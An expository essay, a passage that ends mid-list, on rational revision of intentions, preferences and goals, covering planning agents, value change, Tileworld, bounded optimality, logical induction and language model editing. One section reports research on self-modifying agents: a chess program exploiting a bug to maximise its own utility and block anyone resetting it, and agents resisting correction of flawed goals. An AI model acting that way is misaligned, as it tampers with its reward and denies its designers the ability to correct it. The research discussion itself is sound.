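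Leask's example is a rover that collects rocks on Mars, and several of the problems it meets correspond to Grant and colleagues' axioms. When the rover finds that a rock it meant to collect is the tip of a buried boulder, it should drop the intention, as A2 requires. When its wheels slip and a rock falls into the collection bin by accident, it should stop trying to deposit that rock, as A4 requires, even though its plan for doing so failed. When another rock falls on the ground, the rover should pick it up if it can, because a failed step is not a reason to abandon an unmet goal. If it has room for only some of the rocks, it should choose the combination it prefers, even if this means giving up a rock it has already made progress towards collecting.

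Leask proves that GROVE is weakly rational in Grant and colleagues' sense. The proof covers A1 to A4 but not A5, so it does not show that GROVE maximises benefit as Grant and colleagues define it. GROVE selects the best sequence by the preferences its designer gives it. The result is still useful because it connects a method of execution to conditions that Grant and colleagues had stated without one.

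The unbounded version, however, considers every possible future. Two traces of ten steps each can combine in 184,756 ways, and three in about 5.6 trillion. Leask therefore proposes a bounded version, which samples the possible futures, and states conditions under which this version still commits to a rational execution.

How well sampling works depends on the proportion of futures that are good enough, not directly on the total number of futures. If 1% of the executable interleavings are acceptable and the program draws 300 of them independently at random, it has about a 95% chance of finding at least one acceptable sequence. The chance is the same whether there are a thousand interleavings or a trillion. But if only one of 184,756 is acceptable, 300 samples have less than a 0.2% chance of finding it. Sampling therefore suits a rover with many nearly equivalent routes better than one with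 only one way to complete its mission.

A program that draws a fresh sample at every step could also keep switching between plans of similar quality. It could prevent this by including its current plan among the candidates and changing only when it finds a better one. An unlucky sample would then never lead it to adopt a plan it ranked lower. For an agent that cannot examine every future, keeping the old plan thus both breaks ties and preserves the results of earlier searches.

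## By which values can a change of final goals be judged?

Value maximisation can rank the plans of the man in Paris because his values stay fixed while his plans change. When someone changes her final goals, her values change, so the change could be judged by either her old value function or her new one.

An agent values a life of chess at 10 and a life of music at 2. She could change to value chess at 1 and music at 12. She will choose whichever life she values more at the time, so if she changes, she will give up chess for music.

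| | Stay the same and play chess | Change and play music |
|---|---|---|
| Judged by her present values | 10 | 2 |
| Judged by her values after the change | 1 | 12 |

She would lose 8 by her present values and gain 11 by the new ones. More evidence would not help her, because she already knows all four numbers.

### Minimal change in preferences and desires

The norm of minimal change can be applied without a value function, but it gives an agent no reason to change her final goals, since the smallest change is no change. It applies only once something else requires a change.

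Sven Ove Hansson extended the methods of belief revision to preferences in the 1990s. In theories of this kind, an agent acquires a new preference and disturbs her other preferences as little as she can to make room for it. Suppose she ranks chess above reading and reading above music, and then comes to prefer music to chess. If she changes nothing else, her preferences will be circular. She can avoid this by reversing one more comparison, which gives her either of two rankings:

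- music, chess, reading
- reading, music, chess.

Both changes are the same size, so she needs some other ground for choosing, like the woman with the missing parcel.

*A Qualitative Theory of Cognitive Attitudes and their Change* (Lorini 2021) applies a similar idea to desires. An agent ranks possible situations by how desirable they are and revises the ranking when it acquires a new desire. Radical revision moves every situation that satisfies the new desire above every situation that does not, and keeps the old order within each group. Conservative revision moves only the worst of the situations that do not satisfy the desire, placing them at the bottom.

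In Lorini's example, a self-driving car meets another vehicle at a crossroads and learns that it is an ambulance. The car then acquires a desire that the ambulance should lose no time. Suppose it previously cared most about avoiding a collision and next about its own time:

| Outcome | Old rank | After conservative revision | After radical revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the ambulance waits | 1 | 1 | 2 |
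| Only the car waits | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Both wait | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| They collide | 3 | 3 | 4 |

Conservative revision changes nothing here, because the car already counts as desiring that the ambulance lose no time. In Lorini's logic, an agent desires something if it is absent from all the worst situations. Here those are collisions, in which the ambulance loses time. But the car still ranks first the outcome in which the ambulance waits, and only radical revision makes it give way.

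Neither operation explains why the ambulance should matter to the car. In Lorini's model, desirability is independent of plausibility, so learning a fact does not by itself produce a desire. Someone has to add the desire, just as Grant and colleagues had to instruct the man in Paris to stop wanting to go to London.

### Present values or later ones

Decision theorists usually judge a choice by the values a person has when she makes it. By that standard, the chess player would stay as she is. The standard is less comfortable in a case from Pettigrew's *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2018). Fernando's pension scheme will donate 10% of his payments to effective charities after he retires, but only if he makes a binding commitment now. He wants to do this, but he knows that in retirement he will prefer to give the money to his children. If only his present values count, he should sign, regardless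 of what he will want when he is retired and has to live on the pension.

Judging by later values avoids that result, but a person's later values can depend on what she chooses. The chess player will be glad of her choice either way, by 12 to 1 if she changes and by 10 to 2 if she does not, so the rule "do what you will be glad you did" does not help her decide.

In another of Pettigrew's cases, either choice would look wrong afterwards. Cheragh is deciding whether to write a novel. Writing it would raise her literary standards above the level of the book, so she would wish she had not bothered. If she does not write it, she will keep her present standards, which the novel would have met, and will wish she had written it.

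One could instead judge each life by the values the person would have while living it. The chess player would then compare 10 with 12, and change. But by this rule she should also take a pill that would make her value counting blades of grass at 1,000. The rule implies that what a person does with her life matters less the more easily she can alter her values.

### Agents that can rewrite their goals

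Stephen Omohundro argued in 2008 that any sufficiently intelligent system would try to preserve its goals, because a goal is more likely to be achieved if the system's future self still has it. In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) turned this argument into a theorem and found that the conclusion depends on how the agent evaluates its future.

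At each step in their model, the agent chooses an action and also the utility function that it will have at the next step. It values an action by the formula

value = expected (utility of the result + γ × value of what follows)

where γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. They compare three kinds of agent:

- A hedonistic agent evaluates each future situation by the utility function it will have at that point.
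- An ignorant agent uses its present utility function, and predicts its future actions as if changing that function would not affect them.
- A realistic agent also uses its present utility function, but expects to act on whatever function it has later.

Applied to the chess player, they give three different results:

| Agent | What it expects to do after changing | Value of staying | Value of changing |
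|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | Play music | 10 | 12 |
| Ignorant | Play chess | 10 | 10 |
| Realistic | Play music | 10 | 2 |

The hedonistic agent changes its final goals, the realistic agent refuses to, and the ignorant agent is indifferent and may change them by accident. Utilities in the model run from 0 to 1, but dividing them all by the same positive number would not affect the agents' preferences.

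The hedonistic agent can do better still by adopting a utility function that gives every situation the maximum value of 1. Everitt and colleagues imagine a chess program, rewarded for winning, that exploits a bug in its text interface to make this change. It then has no reason to play well and needs only to stop anyone from changing the function back.

A realistic agent would leave the bug alone, because its future self would win fewer games. The theorem shows more generally that if a realistic agent starts with an optimal policy, every policy it later adopts will also choose optimal actions by its original utility function, in the situations it reaches. To see why, suppose it switched to a policy that would do worse by that function after some observation. Because the agent gives every possible observation some probability, switching would have a lower expected value than keeping the old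 policy, so an optimal agent would not switch.

This does not show that a rational agent ought to judge by its present values. Everitt and colleagues measure performance by the original utility function, and they call it "nearly tautological" that an agent maximising it performs well. They also note that a realistic agent with a badly specified utility function will resist correction, which is a drawback for designers.

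Later work has questioned how far goal preservation extends. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, consider an agent whose choices can each be worse than the best available by up to a small amount ε. Because it discounts the future, a large loss at step t looks small today. The agent may therefore accept a modification that will cost it up to

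ε ÷ γᵗ⁻¹

by the time it reaches step t, until it has nothing more to lose. With γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.01, the most it could ever lose is 10. The worst-case loss is about 0.03 at step 11, 1.9 at step 51 and the full 10 at step 67. By contrast, if the agent optimises perfectly but its utility function is wrong by 0.01, its loss stays at about 0.2 however long it runs. These figures are worst cases, and Tětek and colleagues do not claim that every such agent would do so badly.

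Even a perfect optimiser may have reason to change its goals if others respond to them. *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021) describes a machine whose final goal is to make paperclips. A more intelligent being that can read its source code orders it to make preserving ecosystems its final goal instead. The machine still judges the change by its old values, and it obeys because it works out that obeying will lead to more paperclips than refusing. This case does not refute the theorem, which assumes that the environment responds to the agent's actions and not to changes to the agent itself. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020) presents other cases in which a machine would change its final goal.

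A designer may want an agent to accept corrections but not to seek them out for such rewards. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) gives a test for whether an agent has an incentive to seek them. Suppose a patron offers the chess player a prize for changing her goal, which makes the change worth 17 by her present values. The test caps that value at 10, the value of keeping her goal. Changing is then no longer better than staying, which shows that her original goal, without the cap, gave her an incentive to tamper with it.

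*A timing problem for instrumental convergence* argues that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals. An agent that abandons a goal no longer has that goal, so it is not failing to take the means to any goal it has. This is convincing if the chess player simply stops caring about chess one morning. But if she has to take a pill to change, she decides to take it while she still values chess at 10 and can see that it will leave her with something worth 2.

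### Averaging over past, present and future selves

Pettigrew looks for a compromise between present and later values. He treats a person as a collective of selves with different values. In a later essay, also called *Choosing for changing selves*, he explains that the collective makes the decision. The person uses her present credences, but replaces her present utilities with a weighted average of those of her past, present and future selves.

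Suppose the chess player gives her present self a weight of w and her music-loving self a weight of 1 − w:

- chess: 10w + 1(1 − w) = 1 + 9w
- music: 2w + 12(1 − w) = 12 − 10w

Music wins if w is below 11/19, or about 0.58. With equal weights, music scores 7 and chess 5.5.

The result also depends on which selves count. If she stays with chess, the music-loving self will never exist. Suppose we judge each outcome only by the selves she would have in it. Chess then scores 10 whatever the weights, while music still scores 12 − 10w, so she should change only if w is below 0.2. With equal weights, she should now stay.

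The average also requires a common scale. If the later self's values were 0.1 and 1.2 instead of 1 and 12, her preferences would be the same, but with equal weights chess would win by 5.05 to 1.6. The Zero-One Rule, which Pettigrew discusses, sets each self's worst option at 0 and its best at 1. Here that produces a tie. Doyle's theorem about combining criteria does not apply to someone who can add scores, but she still has to justify comparing the scores of different selves.

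Pettigrew's project summary at the University of Bristol compares this method with averaging climate scientists' judgments about future sea levels. But the scientists all estimate the same quantity, and one with a better record can be given more weight. The chess player and the music lover may agree on every fact, so neither has a better record.

The weights therefore need some other basis, and Pettigrew devotes the second half of his book to them. One difficult case is Blandine, who for years wanted to play in a band but now cares only about particle physics. Friends invite her to join their band on the day a university offers her a place to study physics. She may have to spend her life on something she no longer values if her past selves have much weight, but if they have none, even a promise she made to herself yesterday doesn't count today. A person's weights partly express how much she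 cares about her different selves, and this can change along with her other values.

### Values about values

Some people have views about what they should value. Pettigrew describes Giang, who values seriousness and sees no worth in frivolity, but would like to care about seriousness slightly less. If he spends more time with his friend Gail, his values will gradually become more like hers. His wish to change gives him a reason to see her more often.

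The chess player might have a similar wish. If becoming a music lover were worth 9 to her in itself, changing would be worth 11 by her present values and staying would be worth 10. She would still be judging by her present values, with one more included. That is enough to decide the question for someone whose higher-order values will survive the change. But a recruit to a strict religious order may lose both his love of independence and his wish to be someone who loves it. His old and new higher-order values would then conflict, just as his ordinary values do.

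Coherence is another possible standard. If the chess player values beauty in everything except music, she has some reason to revise her values. She could value music more or care less about beauty, and coherence does not determine which. A devoted chess player and a devoted musician may also both have perfectly coherent values.

### Big decisions

Perhaps nobody can make such a choice rationally in advance. In *Big Decisions* (2017), an essay that first appeared in 2006, Edna Ullmann-Margalit compares decision theory to Newtonian physics, which works for middle-sized objects but not for very small or very large ones. She thinks that decision theory likewise applies only to ordinary, middle-sized decisions. She had already sketched this view in the 1980s in *Opting*, where she distinguishes three ways in which a life can change direction:

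- In opting, someone knowingly makes a decision that will transform her.
- In converting, she becomes convinced that another way of life is the right one.
- In drifting, she takes one small step after another without ever facing the larger decision.

The chess player is opting, and since neither set of values has authority over the other, she may have to pick one, as a shopper picks between identical tins of soup. Picking makes sense for the shopper because she does not care which tin she gets. It is difficult for the chess player because she cares a great deal, and would care about different things depending on what she chose.

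According to Oxford University Press (2021), L. A. Paul makes a related argument that there may be no satisfactory reasons for making what she calls transformative choices, such as whether to become a parent, given certain common assumptions, including some from standard decision theory. Someone who has never had a child cannot know what having one will be like for her, so she cannot assign a value to it. Having the child may also change what she values.

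The lack of knowledge is the easier problem. If the chess player thinks there is a 60% chance that she would come to value music at 12 and a 40% chance that she would value it at 3, she can use the expected value of 8.4. Paul could object that a choice based on such odds, perhaps taken from surveys of other people, is not authentically her own. But better information would not solve the whole problem, because even an agent who knows every number in advance has to decide whose values to use.

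### Aspiration

Paul and Ullmann-Margalit both describe a person facing a single decision. Agnes Callard argues in *Aspiration* (2018) that people seldom acquire important values this way. According to Thomason's review of the book in The Philosophers' Magazine, also titled *Aspiration*, Callard rejects the assumption that deliberation ends in "a simple decision to be changed", after which the change unfolds by itself. On Callard's view, as Thomason summarizes it, future parents imagine having children, try to learn about parenthood, and probably watch or spend time with children to see what being parents would be like. The change is gradual and can include smooth stretches as well as fits and starts. Their decision to go ahead is one event in a longer process.

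Another review, *Aspiration* in The Philosophical Quarterly, gives the example of Gina, a student wondering whether to take a course in music appreciation. She does not value classical music much, but she has glimpsed something in it and is dissatisfied with her indifference. She cannot say exactly what she hopes to gain, because if she fully understood it she would already value it.

Callard calls Gina's reason proleptic, meaning that it anticipates a value she does not yet fully grasp. Such a reason appeals partly to Gina as she is now, for example because she admires a friend who loves Bach, and partly to the value of music as she will understand it if she succeeds. According to the abstract of her paper *Proleptic Reasons*, learning to value something cannot consist in satisfying values one already has. Callard therefore disagrees with internalists, who hold that people's reasons must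 follow from their present desires by rational deliberation.

Suppose Gina starts with the chess player's values, takes the course and ends up valuing music at 12 and chess at 1. Her roommate starts with the same values and gets the same result overnight from a pill. Their old values match, and so do their new ones, so no norm on the relation between old and new values can distinguish the two changes. Gina's old values do not justify her change, and her new values would justify the pill equally well. Unlike her roommate, Gina listened, noticed what she was missing and corrected her responses. Callard has to describe this process to explain why Gina's change was rational.

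This is a stronger case for thinking that the route matters than the one about the brothers and the pharmacy. Hedden could say that the twin reasoned well because his way of reasoning tends to produce beliefs that fit the evidence, and that standard applies to the result. To make the same reply about Gina, he would need a standard for values that does not depend on how people acquire them. An objectivist has one. She believes that music has a certain worth whatever anyone thinks of it, so she can say that aspiration is good because it tends to lead people to value things correctly. Pettigrew finds objectivism implausibly strong. Without it, it is hard to say what was wrong with the pill except that it bypassed Gina's kind of learning. Even if objectivism is true, Gina cannot use the true value of music as a guide before she has learned to hear it.

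*Eros, Interest, and Partiality* criticises Callard for describing aspirants who have no real desire for what they pursue, only an intellectual respect for it. If Gina is simply curious about music, her present values may be enough to explain what she does. She might value an afternoon at a concert more than an afternoon of chess, and the concert might make her want to hear another. Each step would then be rational by the values she had when she took it, even though the whole series of steps was not rational by the values she started with. But this would also be true of someone who drifted into music without trying to learn anything. Callard's account distinguishes aspirants from such people, because an aspirant bored by a great symphony suspects she is missing something and tries again.

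However, a change of values can be gradual and attentive without being rational. A young man might glimpse something attractive in cruelty, find a mentor, feel ashamed of his squeamishness and practise until it is gone. If his change is not rational, that must be partly because of what he has come to value, so Callard's account needs a standard for judging the values people end up with, as well as a description of how they acquire them.

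## How much thought should a change of mind get?

Thinking takes time, so an agent has to decide when to reconsider as well as what to conclude. Gina can take a whole term to find out how much music matters to her, but the man in Paris has a plane to catch. If he replans his journey at every street corner, he will miss the flight, but if he never reconsiders it, he may pay too much for his ticket or fly to a city his colleague has left.

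### Bratman on leaving a plan alone

Michael Bratman argues in *Planning and the Stability of Intention* (1992) that intentions are useful only if people rarely reconsider them. Someone who decides early in the week to fly home on Sunday can think the decision through when she has time. She can then arrange her weekend around the flight, and her husband can plan to meet her. She loses these benefits if she keeps reconsidering. Bratman therefore treats resistance to reconsideration as a defining feature of intention. It follows that a person can reasonably carry out a plan even if thinking again would have led her, just as reasonably, to drop it.

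A person who comes to believe that she cannot do what she intends has to reconsider, but a further reason in favour of her plan normally calls for no new thought. Harder cases lie in between. In one of Bratman's examples, someone who has chosen the theatre over a piano concert finds that the theatre tickets cost more than he expected, though he can still afford them. Bratman calls such news a prima facie trigger of reconsideration.

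Suppose the man in Paris, who has not yet paid for his flight, passes an advertisement for cheap tickets on his way to the taxi. Looking into it would take time and trouble worth 10 to him. If he found a flight that was 60 cheaper, he would change his plan and be 50 better off than if he had walked past. If the saving were only 5, he would still change his plan, but he would be 5 worse off. If there were no cheaper flight, he would be 10 worse off. He doesn't know in advance which of these will happen.

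Bratman says people seldom deliberate about whether to reconsider, because they would get hopelessly tangled up if they did so regularly. Habits usually settle the matter, and he judges a failure to reconsider by the habit behind it. The habit is reasonable if its expected long-term effect on what the person rationally wants is good enough. Suppose the man sees such advertisements on 100 trips and could save 60 on each of 10 of them. Checking every time would gain him 600 but cost him 1,000, so he does better to make a habit of walking past. By Bratman's standard, he acts reasonably even on the ten trips when he misses a cheaper flight. A traveller who walks past in a daze also keeps his plan, but he can't defend this by appealing to a reasonable habit.

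Minimal change and value maximisation both apply to the state an agent ends up in. Here the man's intentions are the same before and after he sees the advertisement, and they may not be the best available. Bratman's norm applies instead to the mechanism that kept them the same.

A habit can also have benefits besides saving thought. If people know that someone rarely cancels, they will be more willing to make plans with him. He can also start writing a book with more confidence if he knows he won't treat every distraction as an excuse to give it up.

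J. J. C. Smart had raised a problem for moral theories with this two-level structure. A rule utilitarian keeps her promises because the rule of keeping them has good consequences. Smart thought it was "superstitious rule-worship" for her to keep a particular promise when she can see that breaking it would do more good. The man in Paris faces the same objection if he already knows that the advertised flight is 60 cheaper, since he values his habit only for its results. Bratman replies that such habits do not cover cases where it is obvious to a person that reconsidering would be worthwhile. She must then reconsider, unless she has a special reason to distrust her own judgment.

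That limit matters in a puzzle by Gregory Kavka. A billionaire will pay you $1 million tomorrow morning if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin would make you sick but not kill you. By the afternoon you will either have the money or not, so you will have no reason to drink, and if you foresee this, you can hardly form the intention. Edward McClennen recommends carrying out such plans anyway, because people who do can win the money. Bratman disagrees, since by the afternoon drinking would obviously be pointless.

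He suggests, however, that the designer of an artificial agent could drop the limit and build in whatever policy has the best long-run results. This would work for a machine that never examines its own policies. But a machine that can examine its reasons for having them would have the same argument as a reflective person for abandoning the policy in the afternoon, and the designer would have to stop it from acting on that argument.

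### Bold and cautious agents

Martha Pollack and Marc Ringuette built a simulation to compare such policies, described in *Introducing the Tileworld* (1990). A robot moves around a grid and earns points by pushing tiles into holes, while the world changes unpredictably. Pollack and Ringuette expected the best policy to depend largely on the environment.

Kinny and Georgeff (1991), in *Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents*, used a simplified version in which the agent only has to walk to a hole. Their bold agent finished its current plan before reconsidering, their cautious agent reconsidered at every step, and another agent reconsidered after a fixed number of steps. Cariani, in *Intention Reconsideration in Artificial Agents*, reports that the bold agent, which he would prefer to call "stubborn", did better when the world changed slowly, because it wasted no time reopening its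 decisions. The cautious agent did best when the world changed very fast.

In *Principles of Intention Reconsideration* (2001), Schut and Wooldridge ran similar experiments on a grid 20 squares across, with 25 trials of 15,000 time steps for each setting. Each hole was worth 10 points and lasted between 240 and 960 steps of the world's clock, and a new one appeared every 60 to 240 steps. They varied how many steps the world took for each step the agent took, from 1 to 80, and how long the agent took to plan, from 0 to 4 of its own steps. They scored each agent by the fraction of available points it collected.

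When planning took no time, the bold agent did better than the cautious one until the world was running about 28 times as fast as the agent. At that speed, a hole lasts for only 9 to 34 of the agent's moves, and the cautious agent did better. The bold agent's advantage at lower speeds is a little surprising, because the cautious agent's extra planning took no time. One possible explanation is that both agents always chose the nearest hole, which is not always the best one, so the cautious agent may sometimes have lost points by switching holes.

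When planning took four steps, the cautious agent suffered most. If a hole is ten moves away and stays where it is, a bold agent plans once and gets there in 14 steps, while a cautious agent plans before every move and needs 50.

### The value of thinking again

Neither agent considers whether thinking is likely to help. Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald proposed in 1991 that an agent should treat a computation as an action and choose it by its expected value:

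value of a computation = expected gain from the better action it may lead to − cost of the time it takes

The gain from a computation is relative to the default action, which is what the agent would do if it stopped thinking now. A computation that could not change what the agent does uses resources for no gain, however interesting its result.

Let p be the chance that the man in Paris will find the flight that is 60 cheaper. The expected value of looking is 60p − 10, so looking is worthwhile only if p is greater than 10/60, or one in six. If the chance is one in ten, as it was over his 100 trips, he should expect to lose 4 by looking. If it is one in four, he should expect to gain 5. Bratman's test, by contrast, classifies individual cases by whether reconsidering would in fact have been worth it. A rational traveller will sometimes look and find nothing, and will sometimes miss a cheaper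 flight because he didn't look.

Russell and Wefald's agent performs the most valuable computation available until none has a positive value, then carries out its default action.

Schut and Wooldridge used this idea to build an adaptive agent for Tileworld. It compares the distance to its chosen hole with an estimate of how close a better one might be:

reconsider if distance to the chosen hole > average distance to a square on the grid ÷ estimated number of new holes since it last deliberated

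Suppose the average distance is 10 and the agent is four moves from its hole. If it estimates that two new holes have appeared, the figure on the right is 5, so it keeps going. If it estimates three, the figure is about 3.3, so it reconsiders.

When planning took no steps, the adaptive agent collected more points than either of the others at every speed. When planning took four steps, it did about as well as the bold agent but made far fewer moves. Schut and Wooldridge conclude that the adaptive agent still outperformed the bold one, which is right if fewer moves are better.

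They also found that the adaptive agent stuck to its plans less when planning took longer. They explain that more can happen while the agent is planning. But one would expect an agent to think less often when it loses more by thinking. Although the theory behind their rule subtracts this loss, the rule they tested leaves it out, so the result does not show that slow thinkers should reconsider more often.

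Cariani objects instead that the rule leaves out how many points each hole is worth and how near the new holes are. He adds that it makes an agent near the edge of the grid more persistent simply because its average distance to other squares is greater. He also doubts that the agent is reasoning about its reasoning, since it only checks a couple of facts about its surroundings.

### The regress

To use the one-in-six rule, the man has to estimate his chance of finding a cheaper flight, which also takes effort. Suppose he thinks the chance is either 5% or 35%, depending on whether it is the low season for airlines, and considers the two equally likely. The average is 20%, so looking without further enquiry is worth 0.2 × 60 − 10 = 2.

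If he first found out whether it was the low season, he would look only when the chance was 35%. That would be worth 0.35 × 60 − 10 = 11 half the time and nothing otherwise, or 5.5 on average. Finding out is therefore worth at most 3.5. If it takes a phone call that costs 4, he should not make the call. But deciding whether to call also took time, and he could ask whether that was worth it.

Russell and Wefald stop the regress with two approximations. The agent considers only one computation at a time, and it values each as if it had to act immediately afterwards. This saves effort, but the agent can overlook computations that are useful only in combination. Suppose the man has to check one website for a cheaper flight and another to see whether it has any seats left. Each check costs 5, and neither would change his plan by itself. The agent would value each at −5 and never start. But if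 there is a 30% chance that both succeed, doing both is worth 0.3 × 60 − 10 = 8.

Schut and Wooldridge point out that finding the best computation still takes a lot of computing. They avoid most of this work because their agent has only one computation to consider, deliberation, and only has to decide whether to do it.

Cariani argues that a test for whether to reconsider must take much less effort than deliberation, or the agent might as well deliberate every time. Such a test will sometimes be wrong, because if it always predicted the outcome of deliberation, deliberation would have no purpose. He proposes that an agent should reconsider when an option that conflicts with its plan is valuable enough in some respect that takes almost no effort to assess. The man in Paris could read the price on the advertisement. Because that price might leave out the charge for luggage, it gives him a reason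 to look further but not a reason to buy.

The regress would make rational choice impossible only if a rational choice had to come from a calculation. In *Rationality and its Roles in Reasoning* (1992), Doyle says that economic theory requires only that an agent choose an option that is best by its own preferences, however it arrives at the choice. A traveller who copies a better-informed companion with similar tastes may choose well without comparing the options.

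This ends the regress, but it also makes lucky guesses rational. Doyle himself compares a fixed rule to a stopped clock that is right twice a day. Bratman's approach excludes such luck by judging the rule over all the occasions when someone uses it.

### Counting the work of a change

The 10 in the man's calculation represents the effort of looking for a better plan, but making the change can take effort too. In *Mechanics and Mental Change* (2013), Doyle objects that standard theories of rationality let any piece of news change any number of beliefs at once. People resist change, and he tries to measure that resistance with concepts from physics.

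He applies these concepts to a truth maintenance system like his program of 1979. The system's stored reasons are its mass, the conclusions it currently accepts are its position, and a change in those conclusions is its velocity. In ordinary step-by-step reasoning, his formula for mechanical work then reduces to a count:

work of a step = number of changes to stored reasons + number of changes to conclusions and other attitudes

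When the airline announced a new timetable, the traveller's program added two reasons, one for the announcement and one linking it to the conclusion that the old timetable was out of date. Two conclusions went in and two went out, which together with the two reasons made the work 6. If a call from the airport had independently supported the belief about Orly, the two conclusions that went out would have stayed in, and the work would have been 4. Distraction takes double the work, because the system has to draw the irrelevant conclusions and later retract them.

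Doyle prefers this count to computing time, which depends heavily on the algorithm and the machine. In *Toward a quantitative theory of belief change* (2010), he had wanted such measures in order to find which of a person's beliefs a persuader could most easily shift.

But Doyle's count, like Grant and colleagues' count of intentions, depends on how the designer divides up the items. It also leaves out the effort of searching for an inference or deciding between alternatives, unless the system does both through recorded reasoning steps. That effort is most of what the man in Paris wants to avoid.

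The analogy with inertia is weaker than Doyle's vocabulary suggests. In physics, it takes more work to bring a heavier body up to a given speed. In Doyle's formula, a system with 10,000 reasons does the same work as one with 10 if the same number of items change. He does expect learning to slow revision, because a revision may then involve more reasons. In his arithmetic, repeating a change reverses it, so a system left in motion would draw and retract its latest conclusions forever. He adds a second force, similar to friction, to bring it to rest. The count of changes is still useful, but someone could adopt it without the mechanics.

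### Judging the program

Russell and Devika Subramanian (1995) avoided the regress by assessing an agent's program and not its individual decisions. A program is bounded optimal if no other program that can run on the same machine would achieve a higher expected utility in the agent's environment:

best program = the program l that maximises V(l, M, E)

Here M is the machine, E is the range of environments the agent may face, and V is the expected utility the agent gets by running program l on M in E. If the program spends time estimating the value of a computation, or estimating whether that estimate is worth making, the agent acts later. V already includes the effect of this delay, so there is no need to account for each level of estimation separately.

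The man in Paris could follow any of several programs. In the last one, he can tell whether it is the low season by glancing at the advertisement, which costs 1:

| Program | Average gain per trip |
|---|---|
| Never look for a cheaper flight | 0 |
| Always look | 2 |
| Phone first, then look if it is the low season | 1.5 |
| Glance first, then look if it is the low season | 4.5 |

The last of these four is best, even though following it means he will sometimes look for a flight that does not exist. He does not have to know the figures in the table to follow it.

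Because the definition compares every program a machine could run, a small difference in the machine can change which program is best. Russell and Subramanian therefore defined a weaker standard, asymptotic bounded optimality. A program meets it if, on sufficiently complex problems, it would do at least as well on a machine faster by some constant factor as the best program does on the original machine. Under this standard, a designer can improve one part of a program at a time without worrying about every lost fraction of a second.

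Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths (2020) apply a similar idea to people in what they call resource-rational analysis. A researcher describes the problem that some part of the mind solves, lists the algorithms the brain might use and the resources each requires, and works out which best balances results against resources. The researcher then compares this prediction with what people do and revises the assumptions if the two do not match.

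Ann's estimate of the chance of rain shows how such a balance works. With n samples, her expected squared error is about 0.143 × (1 + 1/n). Suppose that a squared error of 1 would cost her 100 and that each sample costs 0.1. Her total cost, apart from the error that no amount of sampling can remove, is

14.3/n + 0.1n

This is lowest when n is about 12. Getting closer to the credence that conditionalisation requires would take more effort than it was worth. Lieder and Griffiths explain some well-known biases this way. For example, people who start from an arbitrary number and adjust it towards a better estimate tend to stop too soon, but stopping early may be sensible if each adjustment takes effort.

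Such explanations need independent evidence of how much time and effort thinking takes. If researchers can choose those amounts freely, they can make almost any mistake look like a sensible way to save effort. A good fit with behaviour also does not show that people calculated the balance between effort and accuracy.

Iris van Rooij and colleagues raise the deeper objection that finding the best bounded program can itself be intractable. Suppose a designer has 40 possible checks and the agent has time for only 10. There are about 848 million combinations, and because the checks may overlap, she cannot judge the value of each one separately. In 2018, van Rooij and colleagues studied agents that rely on a toolbox of simple rules of thumb and concluded that fitting such a toolbox to its environment is intractable in general, although it can become feasible under suitable restrictions. Evolution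 and learning face the same difficulty because they also have limited time.

Belief revision had a similar problem, since its norms are often computationally intractable. Bounded optimality moves the difficulty from the agent to whatever produces the agent. This helps somewhat, because a designer may have months to choose a policy that the agent will use a million times under time pressure. She can also compare the four programs in the table, or run bold, cautious and adaptive agents through Tileworld, without having to find the best possible program. The bounded version of GROVE could be tested in the same way. But the objection is still strong against anyone who assumes that people, or programs, have optimal policies just because such policies exist.

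### Logical induction

Thinking can change a person's mind even when she has learned nothing new about the world. She may doubt a mathematical claim, work on it for an hour and find a proof. Standard probability theory cannot represent this, because it gives every logical truth a probability of 1 from the start.

Scott Garrabrant and colleagues (2016) proposed the logical induction criterion as a norm for such changes. They imagine a reasoner who publishes credences in various sentences every day, while a separate process gradually proves theorems. The credences act as prices. If the reasoner gives a sentence a credence of 0.4, a trader can buy a share in it for 40 cents, and the share is worth $1 if the sentence is true.

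Suppose the reasoner gives a claim and its negation a credence of 0.4 each. A trader can buy one share in each for a total of 80 cents and be sure of getting $1. If the reasoner never corrected these credences, the trader could make 20 cents every day. A trader exploits the reasoner if the trader's possible winnings grow without limit while its possible losses stay limited. The criterion requires that no trader whose strategy a computer can run in polynomial time can exploit the reasoner.

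A reasoner who meets this condition will have consistent credences in the limit, and she will learn to trust many patterns of theorems before anyone has proved the individual cases. For example, if the digits of π look random to every fast trader, she will learn to give each possible value of a distant digit a credence of about 0.1 until she has time to calculate it.

Garrabrant and colleagues also published an algorithm that meets the criterion. It goes through the possible traders one by one, gives each a limited budget and combines their trades. Each day it searches for prices at which the combined trader can gain almost nothing, whatever turns out to be true. A fixed-point theorem guarantees that such prices exist. The constructions in AGM theory can be impossible to carry out. A computer could run this algorithm given enough time, but it is far too slow to use, and Garrabrant and colleagues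 offer it as proof that the criterion can be met.

The criterion also does little to constrain what the reasoner believes today. A trader has to make unlimited gains to exploit her, so changing her credences on any finite number of days doesn't affect whether she meets the criterion. She could hold absurd credences for the first million days and still meet it. Under bounded optimality, those days would count against her program, because she has to act on her credences during them.

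## Do language models revise their beliefs rationally?

Garrabrant and colleagues began with a norm and built an algorithm to meet it. Researchers who study language models start instead with a mechanism that changes its answers in response to new information, and they want to know which norm it meets, if any.

A language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to each possible next word, or part of a word, given the text so far. Its weights, the numbers that determine these probabilities, come from training on a large body of text.

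### Two ways to change an answer

Suppose a traveller asks a model where her flight leaves from, and it answers Orly. If she pastes in an announcement that the flight has moved to Charles de Gaulle and asks again, it will probably name the new airport. The announcement is now part of the model's context, the text it is working from. The model's weights have not changed, so if she starts a new conversation without the announcement, she is likely to get the old answer.

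Developers can make a more lasting change by altering the weights, either by training the model on more text or by editing it to change its answer about a single fact. *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) describes an editing method called ROME, which treats part of the network as a memory that links subjects to facts and replaces one link with a small change to the weights.

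*Towards Reliable, Generalizable, and Specific In-Context Knowledge Editing via Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives three conditions for a good edit:

- Reliability: the model gives the new answer to the original question.
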